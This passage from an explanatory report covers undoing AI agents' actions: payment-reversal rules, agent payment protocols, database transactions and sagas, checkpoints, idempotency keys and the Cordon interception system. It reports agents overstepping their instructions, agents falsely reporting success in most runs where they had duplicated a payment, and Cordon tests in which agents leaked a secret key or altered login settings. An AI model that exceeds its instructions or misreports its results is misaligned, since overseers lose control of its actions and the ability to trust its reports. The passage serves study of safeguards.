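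The rule covers scams, not ordinary mistakes. A UK homeowner could not use it if their agent paid the wrong builder and that builder was honest. It's less clear whether the rule would apply if a fake builder fooled the agent and the homeowner never saw the request.

Later that October, the UK also gave banks back some of the lost time. Banks had been required to complete a payment by the end of the next business day, but they can now take up to 72 hours longer if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has deceived the customer. The money stays in the customer's account during that time, so the bank can cancel the payment without anyone else's agreement.

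Since October 2025, the European Union has required banks in the euro area to offer instant transfers, which arrive within ten seconds, and to compare the recipient's name with the account number before the customer confirms. If the two do not match, the bank warns the customer, who can still go ahead.

This check would catch a wrongly copied digit in an account number, but not the mistake made by the homeowner's agent, because the wrong builder's name and account number belong together. The warning also helps only if whoever receives it responds sensibly, and an agent that both enters the payment and reads the warning may treat a mismatch as a formality and continue.

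The US Federal Reserve amended FedNow's operating terms in *Effective June 24, 2025* (2025) to add account activity thresholds, which let a bank limit the number or total value of payments an account can send in a given period. Operators of payment systems that make transactions final within seconds have put more effort into automatic checks beforehand, as stock exchanges have with price bands.

### When an AI agent makes the payment

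A customer who gives an AI agent a card and a general instruction may not have authorized the purchase the agent makes. Most legal protection depends on whether the customer authorized the purchase, and it varies with the kind of card, according to speakers at a November 2026 banking conference covered in PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

Federal Regulation E covers debit card payments and other electronic transfers from a consumer's bank account. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, concludes that a customer who hands over login details has authorized what follows, even if the agent goes beyond its instructions. FBT Gibbons, another law firm, describes an agent told to buy a replacement filter that buys the wrong one at double the price. The customer probably cannot dispute this as an unauthorized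 transfer.

Under Regulation Z, credit card customers can dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that arrived different from what was agreed, even if they authorized the purchase in the legal sense. The homeowner's $5,000 is therefore much safer from the agent's mistake on a credit card than on a debit card.

Regulators have not yet applied either rule to an AI agent, and Chargeflow treats the question as open. Goodwin is more confident that customers bear the risk in a dispute with their bank, and sees the main uncertainty in disputes between customers and the companies that provide the agents.

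Goodwin illustrates this with a flight booking. The agent finds a ticket that meets every stated requirement but leaves the customer one hour to change planes, clear customs and recheck luggage. The customer never asked for a connection they could make because nobody would think to. A spending cap would not catch this error, and a court would have to decide what the instructions implied.

### Visa's rules and the merchant's loss

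Chargeflow reports that the October 2026 edition of Visa's rules makes the cardholder responsible for anything a registered agent provider does, as if the cardholder had made the payment. The agent must buy only within criteria the cardholder set, and an order confirmation must remain available for at least 120 days.

But Visa did not create a separate procedure for disputes over agents' purchases, so banks still handle them under the ordinary rules, where the outcome depends largely on how the customer describes the problem. If the homeowner says they never authorized the payment, the new rule weakens their claim. If the homeowner accepts that the agent acted but complains that nothing was built, the builder pays by default. Visa has not explained how a bank should weigh the new rule in either case.

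Merchants therefore carry much of the risk from agents they do not control. In payment disputes, they usually defend themselves with evidence that a person browsed their site and chose a product, such as the location of the customer's device. When an agent visits, it leaves the address of the AI company's server instead. According to TinyFish, a newsletter from an AI agent company, the useful evidence would be what the customer asked for, how the agent understood the request, and why it chose one product over another. The dispute system does not yet collect this information.

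A merchant with too many disputes can also lose its ability to accept cards. In the US, Visa's monitoring program applies to merchants that have at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes a month, if these reach 1.5% of their online sales. In an invented example from Chargeflow, customers dispute 0.6% of ordinary orders and 6% of agents' orders. If agents place a fifth of all orders, the combined rate is 1.68%. Nobody has published a real dispute rate for agents' orders, so the 6% may be far too high.

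Some retailers have banned AI agents from their sites, according to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026). They may have several reasons, but a merchant that has to pay for the mistakes of other people's agents has an obvious reason to ban them. A generous right to reverse payments protects an agent's owner only while merchants are willing to deal with the agent.

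A New York enforcement attorney on the PYMNTS panel argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. Card networks could adopt such a rule, but none currently does. It would put the loss on the company best able to improve the agent, much as the UK rule puts it on banks. Payment processor Worldpay considers the division of liability largely unresolved once a dispute goes beyond plain fraud.

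### Insurance and checks for agents' purchases

In April 2026, American Express announced plans to insure its customers against some of these errors. One of its executives told Fortune (2026) at the time that there had probably been as many press releases about purchases by agents as actual purchases. Agents have become more active since then. In July, Visa (2026) announced that agents were completing live purchases on participating European merchants' sites.

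The terms in American Express's *The next generation of commerce* show how narrow such insurance may have to be. The agent must be registered and must send American Express a record of what the customer approved. The customer must first try to return the purchase, if possible. American Express then covers the charge and reasonable related costs if the purchase differed from that record.

It may reject claims that rest on a subjective request, such as one for the "best" product. A company cannot easily insure an error that nobody can confirm afterwards. The homeowner would have a good claim if the recorded request named the right builder, but a poor one if the request was only for a good builder nearby.

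Other companies are concentrating on what happens before the payment. Several have published protocols, which are shared technical rules for how agents identify themselves and pay. FBT Gibbons describes three of them:

- With Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, the software rejects a payment that exceeds the customer's limits.
- With the protocol from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, the agent gets a token that works for only one merchant and one total.
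- Google's protocol requires the customer's digital signature on the instructions and on the contents of the cart.

Spending limits and merchant-specific tokens are automatic checks before payment that also leave evidence for later disputes. A $5,000 spending limit would not have stopped the homeowner's payment to the wrong builder, because the amount was right. A token tied to the correct builder would have stopped it. But someone has to choose the merchant before the software can issue that token, and if the agent chooses the wrong builder, the token will allow the payment.

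None of the protocols decides who pays when a purchase goes wrong. OpenAI's guidance leaves refunds and chargebacks to the merchant.

OpenAI also still relies on pre-approval. In November 2026 it launched a wallet that lets its agents pay by card for some US subscribers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a security check for every purchase, such as a face or fingerprint scan, and the customer sees the items and the total before approving. Customers keep their cards' existing protections for eligible disputes. OpenAI expects customers to delegate more over time, but it started by having them approve each purchase, even though credit cards offer the strongest right of reversal of any system in the table.

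A law the European Commission proposed on November 11, 2026, would let customers decide for themselves, when they first use a shopping agent, whether to approve each of its contracts, approve only the ones that fit certain conditions, for example on price, or leave every decision to the agent. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to agree on the law. In the UK, the Treasury closed a consultation on agents' payments in October and had not published a response by mid-November, according to Chargeflow.

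### Agents that pay in stablecoins

None of these card protections apply when an agent pays in stablecoins. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, designed a protocol called x402 for such payments. A website asks for payment, the agent sends back a signed stablecoin payment, and the transaction settles at once with no person involved. FBT Gibbons notes that neither the customer nor the merchant has any right to a reversal or a chargeback.

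Many stablecoin issuers can freeze coins, and some can undo transfers. But most do so only after a request from a court or the police, and they have no set deadlines or standards of evidence for ordinary mistakes. An issuer might freeze $5 million in stolen coins, but it has little reason to investigate why an agent bought the wrong data for $5.

Small payments can add up to a large loss because a fast agent may make thousands before its owner notices an error. A software fault that repeats a payment after a restart also costs more when nobody has to return the duplicate.

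If a payment is final and the recipient is unknown or refuses to return the money, the owner can't get it back unless someone else compensates them. The owner can limit this loss by giving the agent a separate wallet with little money in it. If the wallet holds $50, the agent can lose at most $50, however fast it pays and however long the mistake goes unnoticed.

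## How software lets an AI agent's work be undone

A program that controls its own files and database can usually save the old version before it changes anything and restore it later without asking anyone, whereas a bank often needs someone else's consent to recover a payment. But an agent's emails and bookings leave the program's control, so software has to handle them differently.

### Three kinds of action

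In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) sorted a computer system's actions by what should happen to them if a task fails. Gray worked at Tandem Computers, which made computers designed to keep running when parts broke.

Gray called an action "unprotected" if nobody needs to undo it, such as writing notes to a temporary file. An action is "protected" if the system can undo it, and must do so if the task fails, such as changing a record in a database. An action is "real" if nobody can undo it, such as operating a cash dispenser or an airplane wing.

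Whether an action can be undone can depend on the software around it. A file deletion can be undone if the system keeps a copy, but not otherwise. An email can be withdrawn while it is still a draft, but not after it is sent.

In Gray's model, a task's actions form a transaction, which either takes effect as a whole ("commits") or has no effect ("aborts"). The system performs protected actions right away and undoes them if the transaction aborts, but delays real actions until the transaction commits. Today's systems for undoing an agent's work largely follow the same rule.

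### Rolling back from a log

Suppose an agent moves $100 from a firm's travel budget, which holds $300, to its training budget, which holds $50. Before making each change, the database writes a log entry with the old value and the new one ($300 and $200 for the travel budget). If both changes succeed, the database adds a commit entry to the log, and the new values stand. If the computer crashes after the first change, $100 has left one budget without reaching the other. When the database restarts, it finds no commit entry for the transaction and restores the travel budget to $300.

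The software must restore old values in reverse order. If the agent changed the travel budget from $300 to $200 and then to $150, restoring the old values in their original order would leave $200, while working backwards through the log leaves the correct $300. The computer may also crash during the undo, so each undo step must be safe to repeat. Setting the budget to $300 twice is harmless, but adding $100 back twice would make the budget too high.

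Rollback also requires that nobody acts on a change before it commits. If a colleague sees only $200 in the travel budget and cancels a trip, putting the $100 back does not reinstate it. Databases therefore lock a changed record, so anyone else who needs it has to wait.

The transactions Gray knew lasted a second or two, so the waiting did little harm, but an agent may work for hours. Gray saw this problem with tasks that last days, such as travel arrangements. One danger is deadlock, in which two tasks each wait for the other and neither can finish. By the estimate Gray used, the frequency of deadlock rises with the fourth power of transaction size, so doubling the size would make deadlocks 16 times as frequent.

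Once a transaction has committed, only another transaction can change its effects. If a payroll program underpays someone, for example, the firm makes a second payment for the difference. Gray called this a compensating transaction and compared it to bookkeeping. Accountants correct a wrong entry by adding another instead of erasing it, so the books keep the whole history.

### What coding agents save

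Most users of AI agents encounter rollback as checkpoints, which are saved copies of a project's files that they can return to.

Some makers present checkpoints as a replacement for pre-approval. *Checkpoints*, a guide from the makers of the coding agent Cline, suggests approving file edits and commands automatically, reviewing the final result and restoring an earlier checkpoint if something is wrong. According to the guide, "the cost of a mistake drops to nearly zero". Cline copies the project's files after every tool use, so this may be close to true for a bad edit. But checkpoints restore only files and the conversation, so they can't reverse an automatically approved command that sends a message or changes a remote database.

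According to Microsoft's guide *Review and revert agent changes*, restoring a checkpoint in its code editor, VS Code, does not reverse finished commands, network requests, deployments or changes to outside services. Users have to look for whatever recovery tools those services offer.

Checkpoints can also miss changes to the project's own files. Claude Code saves a checkpoint at every prompt, but it records only changes the agent makes with its file-editing tools. If the agent deletes a file by running a command, rewinding won't bring the file back. Rewinding also usually won't reverse edits by subagents, which are extra copies of the agent that handle part of a task. Whether the user can undo a change therefore depends on which tool the agent used, and a user who approves actions automatically may not know which one it was. In automatic mode, the classifier partly makes up for this.

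Checkpoints also have a correction window. Claude Code keeps copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. Anyone who finds a bug two months later needs ordinary version control, which Anthropic recommends for permanent history.

Restoring files can destroy good work along with bad. GitHub's help page for its command-line agent, Copilot CLI, describes a rewind that restores the files Copilot changed and skips any the user has edited since. The software also skips files over 10 megabytes and saves nothing for a turn in which more than 500 files changed, which could well be the turn a user most wants to undo. But according to a warning on the same page, rewinding reverts the whole workspace, including the user's own edits, and deletes new files. These descriptions contradict each other, and a user in a hurry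 has no way to know whether the warning is left over from an older version.

Databases are harder to include in a rollback. Replit hosts apps that people build with its AI agent. According to the company's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, the agent saves the database's contents along with the code at each checkpoint, but a rollback leaves the database as it is by default. Users can choose to include the development database, which they use for testing. Restoring the production database, which holds the live app's data, is a separate procedure.

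According to Gemini CLI's *Checkpointing*, Google's command-line agent also saves the tool call it was about to make. After a restore, it proposes the same call again, and the user can run it, change it or ignore it. The feature is off by default.

Giving the user that choice makes sense because the agent may otherwise repeat its mistake. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had the AI model Claude analyze 95 failed runs of systems made up of several agents. Claude judged that restoring the agents' own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the runs, and that in 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again.

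Restoring a checkpoint can also make an agent forget what it has already done in the outside world. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that buys one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets the purchase approved and authorizes payment to a supplier. Then it returns to the checkpoint to compare another supplier. If the software looks only at the restored files, it may ask for approval again or go ahead with the second supplier, even though the agent has already authorized payment to the first. Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a record of past authorizations that the agent can't change and that no restore erases.

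### Sagas

Gray used a travel agent to show where the transaction model fails. Airlines, hotels and car rental companies each run their own systems. Each booking is final as soon as it goes through. The travel agent cannot lock the airline's database while looking for a hotel. If the customer cancels, the travel agent has to cancel each booking separately.

Garcia-Molina and Salem developed this approach in *SAGAS* (1987) for long tasks that delay shorter ones by holding on to database resources. A saga splits the long task into a series of short transactions, so other users' transactions can run in between. Each transaction in the saga has its own compensating transaction. The system ensures that either all the saga's transactions finish or compensating transactions make up for those that did.

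If T4 fails after T1 to T3 have committed, the system runs the compensating steps C3, C2 and C1, in that order. According to *What Is Saga Pattern?*, an explainer by the software vendor Tacnode, programmers now use the same method, including the reverse order, for tasks that run across several services or databases.

Suppose an AI agent arranges a visit to a client. It books a flight, reserves a hotel room and emails the client the arrival time.

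| Step | Compensating step | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| T1: buy a $400 plane ticket | C1: cancel the ticket | The airline's cancellation fee, and a higher fare if the trip goes ahead later |
| T2: reserve a room | C2: cancel the reservation | A charge if the deadline has passed; the hotel may have turned away another guest |
| T3: email the host | C3: send a second email calling off the visit | The host has read both messages and may have moved other meetings |

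If the hotel is full, T2 fails and the agent runs only C1, which cancels the flight. If the airline keeps $50 of the fare, the firm loses that money. If the trip falls through after the agent has emailed the host, the agent runs all three compensating steps, and the host has to rearrange the day a second time.

The order of the steps determines how much has to be undone when one fails. If the hotel offers free cancellation, the agent should reserve the room first. If the hotel is full, there is nothing to undo, and if the flight is sold out, the agent only has to cancel the room. The email should go last because it is the hardest step to undo fully. Whoever designs the saga can work out this order in advance, but an agent that plans as it goes may send the email first because the user mentioned it first.

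Compensating steps can also fail, for example because the airline's website is down or the agent has lost the booking reference. Gray proposed that each step return the name of its compensating transaction and the details needed to run it, and that the system keep these in a log. For an AI agent, such a log is safer than relying on the language model to keep track of a booking reference or to work out the reversal later, as the GoEx prototype sometimes did. As a last resort, Gray suggested, the compensating transaction might just send the message "Help, I can't handle this" to a person.

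A more serious weakness is that a saga reacts only when a step fails, so it does not detect a task that was completed wrongly. If the agent books the wrong weekend, every step succeeds, and nothing triggers a compensation until somebody notices. Knight Capital's bad trades went through for the same reason.

Some systems for AI agents check whether an action should be undone. *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, an essay by miclchen proposing ways to make agents' actions reversible, describes one called STRATUS. Developed by IBM Research and the University of Illinois, STRATUS repairs faults in cloud computing systems. It makes changes in transactions, assesses after each one whether the cloud system is in a better state, and rolls the change back if it isn't. It also rejects destructive actions it could not recover from, such as deleting a database, before they run. The agent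 then has to find a reversible alternative or ask a person.

The STRATUS paper reported that agents using transactions did significantly better on tests of cloud repair than agents without them. Cloud repair is a favorable case, though, because software can measure whether a service is running again but has no similar way to measure whether an agent booked a trip for the right weekend.

SagaLLM, from Stanford, applies sagas to several language-model agents that plan together. Separate agents check the work, and the system keeps a lasting record of the plan. These checkers could detect the wrong weekend if the record contains the right one, but not if the record itself is wrong.

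### Holding outward actions

Gray's rule for real actions was to delay them until the rest of the task had succeeded. A held effect is an outward action, such as an email, that software has prepared but not yet released. Gmail's "undo send" button cancels a message that Gmail has held for up to 30 seconds, rather than recalling one already sent. UK banks can also hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours.

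A 30-second undo window is long enough for a person who sees a typo just after pressing the button, but it helps much less for an agent that nobody is watching. An agent that takes 1,000 actions an hour takes about eight in 30 seconds, and a reviewer who spends a minute on each would not finish checking the first before its undo window closed.

A longer hold gives reviewers time to look at many actions together. miclchen gives the invented example of a recruiting agent that drafts eight replies to candidates, three calendar invitations, five updates to candidates' records and one message to a manager. All 17 wait in a queue until a person has looked through them, which miclchen estimates would take three to five minutes for an hour of the agent's work.

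That is 11 to 18 seconds for each action. It may be enough to check a routine calendar invitation, but the figure is a guess, and nobody has shown that reviewers would catch a bad action at that speed. A queue of 17 mostly harmless actions could also make reviewers as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's experiment.

### Cordon

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines rollback and held effects in one system for AI agents. Its main example is an agent that investigates why a service has failed. The agent reads and summarizes the service's logs, which contain a secret key, then writes a note about the repair and prepares a message to the staff's Slack channel. Each action is reasonable by itself, but if the summary includes the key, the message exposes it.

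Cordon sits between the agent and its tools and treats the whole job as one transaction:

1. The agent reads the logs. Cordon notes that the result contains a secret, and keeps track of anything the agent derives from it.
2. The agent writes its note to a shadow copy of the files. When it reads the files again, it sees its own changes, but nobody else does.
3. The Slack message goes into an outbox and stays there.
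4. When the work is done, Cordon checks it as a whole. It looks at where the information came from, where it is going, which files would change and what the user has authorized.
5. If the check succeeds, Cordon copies the changes to the real files and releases the message. Otherwise it discards the shadow copy and cancels the message. It can also hold a particular action until a person approves it.

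In the example, Cordon can trace a path from the secret key through the summary to the message. A filter that searches outgoing messages for the key itself might miss it if the agent has rewritten or encoded it.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 short tasks that each led the agent toward something harmful. With no protection, the agent did the harmful thing in all 45. Existing kinds of defense, which the researchers adapted for the test, stopped it in 14 tasks, detected it too late in five and missed it in 26. Cordon stopped it in all 45 before anything took effect.

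In one task, a routine-looking helper command also changed a sensitive settings file for remote logins. A check of the command alone found nothing unusual, but Cordon ran it on the shadow copy, detected which file it changed and blocked the change. In another task, a cleanup command deleted many files inside a folder where the agent was allowed to work. A sandbox, which confines a program to certain folders, could permit this, but the number of pending deletions exceeded Cordon's limit.

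The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because Chen and colleagues built the workflows themselves, and the rules that Cordon enforces also define what counts as a violation in such tests. The result shows that Cordon can catch the problems it was designed for, but not how often real agents cause other kinds of harm. Cordon would probably allow a trip booked for the wrong weekend, since the agent would have permission to book a trip and the email would contain nothing secret.

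Blocking everything would also stop all 45, so it matters whether Cordon interferes with ordinary work. On samples from two standard sets of harmless tasks, the agent scored 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it on one set, and 100% with and without it on the other. Chen and colleagues treat the 2.5-point difference as noise.

A separate test measured rollback in 15 trials with scripted mistakes and no language model. Cordon's median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds, and the task could continue correctly afterwards in all 15. Two common ways of restoring files with the version-control program Git took 11 and 12 milliseconds and left a median of 73 differences, because Git's restore commands ignore untracked files. A more thorough Git cleanup worked in 12 of the 15 trials. It failed when the agent had changed a file's permissions, which ordinary Git doesn't fully record.

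Cordon rolls back quickly because the changes never reached the real files, so the software only has to discard them. But it does more work beforehand, and it took 179 milliseconds to get from the faulty step to a confirmed recovery, compared with 100 to 111 for Git. Both delays are far too short for a person to notice, and detecting a faulty step usually takes much longer.

Cordon's guarantees end when it releases an action. It cannot recall a Slack message after checking and releasing it, though it keeps a record that could help someone compensate for the message. If the computer crashes while a message is going out, Cordon does not resend it without evidence that the first attempt failed. It also cannot roll back changes made through tools whose effects it does not detect, so it either blocks those tools or records that the agent went outside the part of the system Cordon can restore.

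### Whether holding is pre-approval under another name

Checking Cordon's outbox before release is advance approval if a person does it and an automatic pre-check if software does. Holding back emails, payments and other outward actions is therefore not after-the-fact correction, and its success doesn't show that people can safely let agents act first and repair the damage later. Cordon's handling of files comes closer to that, because the agent makes its changes and can build on them before anyone decides whether to keep them.

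But approving a whole task is quite different from approving every step. If the agent that takes 1,000 actions an hour needs an average of 200 per task, a reviewer who approves whole tasks makes five decisions an hour and can spend 12 minutes on each. Reviewers who approve single actions have a minute for each and little idea of how it fits with the rest.

The reviewer also sees what the agent produced. After a cleanup command has run on the shadow copy, the reviewer can read a list of what it deleted instead of having to guess beforehand. Patil and colleagues claimed this advantage for judging results instead of proposals, and a shadow copy offers it before anything is actually deleted.

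Chen and colleagues' figures give a little support to this reply. When every risky action in their test was approved, the 45 tasks needed 45 approvals, one per task on average. The mean time per task rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds, including the wait for approval, which would presumably be much longer with a busy person. But the tasks were very short. Without Cordon, the agent called its language model only 162 times across all 45, fewer than four times per task. The saving should be much larger on a task with 200 actions, but so should the number of results to review, and the test did not include such tasks.

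Holding also has a drawback that rollback doesn't, because an agent can't hold a message if it needs the reply to continue. Suppose the agent has to ask the host which weekend is convenient before it can book anything. If the email stays in the outbox, the host never replies and the task stops. If the software releases the email early, a person or program has to judge that message separately, and whoever reviews the finished task will see it too late to stop it.

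The same problem affects purchases. A flight booking held in an outbox doesn't reserve a seat, and the fare may rise while the agent looks for a hotel. The agent would do better to buy the ticket and cancel it if necessary, as in a saga, and hold only the email that confirms the visit. Gray's later version of the model allows the system to undo some actions within a task, put off others and compensate for the rest.

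An agent that doesn't know its message is being held may also act as if it had been sent. In miclchen's example, the agent writes a follow-up that refers to an email the recipient never got. The software can tell the agent which messages are still pending, but the agent then has to plan around them. It can instead simulate a world where every message has gone out, but this causes trouble if the reviewer later rejects one. The delay alone can make holding messages useless for urgent work, such as warning customers about a service failure.

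Holding an agent's output for review is therefore more useful when the agent can do more of the job before it needs a response from outside. A coding agent can often write and test a whole feature before anyone else needs to see it, so one review at the end may be enough. An agent that negotiates with suppliers or answers customers' questions needs a reply after almost every message. If a person has to release each message before the conversation can continue, the firm is again approving every action in advance.

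## Why a restored copy may not repair the damage

A firm that lets an AI agent act without prior review relies on being able to undo the agent's mistakes. But an undo can run without an error message and still not repair the damage. It may erase work that people did after the mistake, or reset the agent without reversing the payments it made. It may also come after others have relied on the mistake.

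### Erasing later work

Suppose an agent wrongly changes a paragraph in a shared report at 10 a.m. A colleague adds two pages at noon, and at 2 p.m. someone restores the copy saved at 9:59. This undoes the agent's change but also deletes the colleague's two pages.

Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this with small text files. In each test, one edit stood for the agent's mistake and a later one for a colleague's work. Restoring the whole saved file erased the colleague's edit every time. A more cautious method restored the saved copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. This protected the colleague's work but left the mistake for a person to deal with.

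They also tried a three-way merge, which compares the file before the agent's edit, just after it, and now, to separate the agent's edit from the colleague's. When the edits were in separate paragraphs, the software removed the agent's and kept the colleague's in all four files. When both edits changed the same line, it left the file unchanged. That is sensible, because if an agent changes "ships in May" to "ships in June" and a colleague adds "weather permitting", software can't tell whether the colleague was relying on June.

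One failure in the database tests was less obvious. A tool created a table, someone added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table along with the row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so comparing the two states would have shown a perfect restoration.

A safer undo restores the old value only if the current value is still the one the agent wrote. If an agent raises a price from $10 to $12, the undo command is "set the price to $10 if it is still $12". If a colleague has since set the price to $15, the command does nothing. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, commands like this preserved the later value whenever someone had changed the same row.

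Even Git, which programmers trust to restore earlier versions of their work, can fail to restore everything. The documented way to undo a commit worked for ordinary commits. When the commit completed a merge, which combines two lines of work, the undo brought back the files but not the markers Git uses to track an unfinished merge. If the user then committed again, Git would record an ordinary change, and the project's history would no longer show that the two lines had joined.

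In another test, a contributor committed a file after the agent's commit. The undo steps back one commit from the latest, so it removed the contributor's commit and left the agent's in place. The contributor's file was still on the disk, and a simple check of which commit was the latest would have prevented the error.

These tests were small and artificial. Waghmare and Sufi used four versions of one kind of text file and two versions of each Git and database case. They picked cases to test particular claims about recovery, so the results show that these failures can happen but not how often they do. Every later edit was complete before the undo began, so they did not test an undo that runs while someone else is still typing.

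The loss can be much larger when a firm restores a whole database. *Recovery from "Bad" User Transactions* (Lomet, Vagena and Barga, 2006) describes the usual remedy for a bad transaction, which is to load a backup and bring it forward to just before the mistake. In a busy system, this removes hundreds or even thousands of valid transactions that came later. Staff often have to re-enter them by hand, and some may turn out differently the second time.

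### Restoring the agent but not the world

Suppose a user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, describe how the agent can pay twice:

1. The software saves a checkpoint before the payment.
2. The agent makes up a reference number and sends the transfer, and the bank pays Bob.
3. The agent asks another service to confirm the receipt, gets a garbled reply and crashes.
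4. The software restarts the agent from the checkpoint, which contains no record of the payment.
5. The agent sends the transfer again with a new reference number. The bank treats it as a new payment, and Bob now has $1,000.

The restoration worked, but the bank did not catch the repeated request because its reference number had changed. A language model writes each request afresh. Ordinary programs tend to send an identical request when they retry, and the standard advice to developers assumes that agents will too.

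Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 major frameworks, the software kits and tools for building and running agents. None guaranteed that an action in an outside system would happen exactly once. Users of one framework had reported duplicate emails, and users of another, repeated charges. These reports show that the problem occurs, but not how common it is. Google warns in the documentation for its kit that rewinding an agent does not restore outside systems, and leaves that to the developer.

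Saving the checkpoint at a different moment does not solve the problem. If the software pays Bob first and saves afterwards, a crash in between leaves no record of the payment, and the restarted agent pays him again. If it saves "paid" first, a crash before the payment means Bob gets nothing. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders on 96 tasks that involved payments, messages and changes to outside resources. Acting first failed in 90 of them and saving first failed in 93. The study deliberately timed the crashes for the worst possible moment, so these figures don't measure how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

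### Request numbers and records

The usual remedy is a unique request number, which programmers call an idempotency key. The bank stores the number with the result of the payment. If the same number arrives again, the bank returns that result instead of paying again. This works only if the bank supports such numbers and the agent reuses the original one.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models on simulated services in 25,930 runs, most with a deliberate fault. When a service had done the work but its confirmation got lost, the six leading models usually checked what had happened before trying again, and duplicated the action in 0.5% of cases.

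Agents did much worse when the first request was still on its way. In 56% of cases, the agent checked, found nothing and sent the request again, and then both went through. Li proves that checking cannot rule out a duplicate unless there is a known limit on how long a request can be delayed. When delays varied from 40 seconds to two hours, software that waited up to an hour before checking got 84% of tasks exactly right, compared with 94% for software that attached request numbers.

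When Li made every service accept request numbers, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents retried a delayed request with its original number 432 times, and none of these retries caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a number or changed the number when they retried. Li suggests that the surrounding software should assign one number to each intended action and override any number the model supplies.

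However, request numbers prevent duplicates only if the services recognize them. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test with two small open models on 12 tasks. Retrying caused duplicates in 53% of runs, and adding request numbers reduced this only to 45%, because just three of the services recognized the numbers. Those three had no duplicates.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes computing the number from the agent's identity, the type and content of the action, and the approximate time, so that a retry produces the same number. But if the software rounds the time down to the hour, for example, a payment sent at 9:59 and retried at 10:01 gets two different numbers. Two genuine $500 payments to Bob in the same hour would get the same number, and the bank would ignore the second. A retry also gets a new number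 if the model rewords the payment note.

The software can also keep a record of its outside actions, such as payments, where a restore won't erase it. It writes one entry before sending a request and another when the result arrives. If it restarts and finds the first entry without the second, the record doesn't show whether the payment went through, so the software has to ask the bank or a person.

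*Nexus* (2026) tests a crash in this gap. An agent had finished three of six steps in an outside service when it crashed, before it could record the third. Without a record, the restarted agent repeated all three steps in each of six runs, causing 18 duplicates. With a guard that treated the missing result as unknown, the software stopped and waited for someone to tell it to continue. *Agent libOS* (2026) similarly blocks automatic retries after an unknown outcome until there is enough evidence to settle it. Both designs reduce duplicate actions but add a delay and sometimes require a human decision.

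Agents also rarely notice their duplicates, which is a problem for a firm that relies on correcting them later. In Li's test, the agent reported success in 90% of the runs in which it had duplicated something, so the firm would have to find the duplicate in the bank's records rather than the agent's report. Li counted a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunded it, because the customer had still paid twice.

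### When others build on the mistake

Suppose an agent records a supplier's price as $210 instead of $120. A colleague uses the price in a quote, someone else uses the quote in a budget, and a manager cancels an order because of the budget. Restoring the correct price doesn't correct the quote or the budget, or reinstate the order.

The table shows how the repair time grows if each wrong record takes ten minutes to find and fix. In the middle column, people reuse only the original price, once an hour. In the right-hand column, they reuse every wrong record once an hour.

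| Detection delay | Only the price is reused | Every wrong record is reused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 records, 20 minutes | 2 records, 20 minutes |
| 2 hours | 3 records, 30 minutes | 4 records, 40 minutes |
| 4 hours | 5 records, 50 minutes | 16 records, 2 hours 40 minutes |
| 8 hours | 9 records, 1 hour 30 minutes | 256 records, 42 hours 40 minutes |

Real records would not keep doubling, because people never reuse most of them. But other agents may read and reuse records much faster than once an hour, so the early growth could take minutes.

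Lomet and colleagues built a database that finds the dependent records by logging what each transaction reads. In their example, the first of six transactions is wrong. The third uses its result, the fifth uses the third's and the sixth uses the fifth's. Restoring the database to its state before the first transaction would remove all six. Tracing the reads removes the first, third, fifth and sixth but keeps the second and fourth, which never used the bad data. If someone had noticed the mistake after the second transaction, only the first would have needed removing.

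The log covers only transactions that write to the database. If a salesperson looks up the wrong price and quotes it to a customer over the phone, the log won't show the quote. Someone also has to identify the original mistake, usually by hand.

Agents that keep memories between sessions can spread their own mistakes in the same way. If an agent wrongly remembers that a customer always flies business class, it may plan an expensive trip, book it and then save a new memory that the customer has a large travel budget. Deleting the first memory leaves the second in place. Clearing all the memories would also delete the correct ones.

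*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to trace such errors. The software follows the links from a faulty memory to everything that used it, keeps whatever has independent support and redoes only the steps that affect the answer. On 150 constructed cases, it produced a correct new answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the best alternative, and kept every correct memory.

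After the narrower repair, the failure came back in 26.6% of cases when the agent used the repaired memory again, compared with 12.1% for the alternative, which redid more of the work. The researchers also told the software which memories were faulty, so the test didn't measure whether it could detect them. The method can't undo a booking or any other outside effect.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, recommends linking each outside action to the records that justified it. If one of those records turns out to be wrong, the firm has a limited list of payments and messages to correct. Such links still seem rare, since only 27 of the 435 works in the survey described any way to roll back.

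### What a claim of reversibility must show

Waghmare and Sufi's conditions for a restorable action are a saved state, the authority to put it back and no outside effects. Their experiments led them to add that a firm claiming an action is reversible should also be able to show that the undo procedure works and protects later work.

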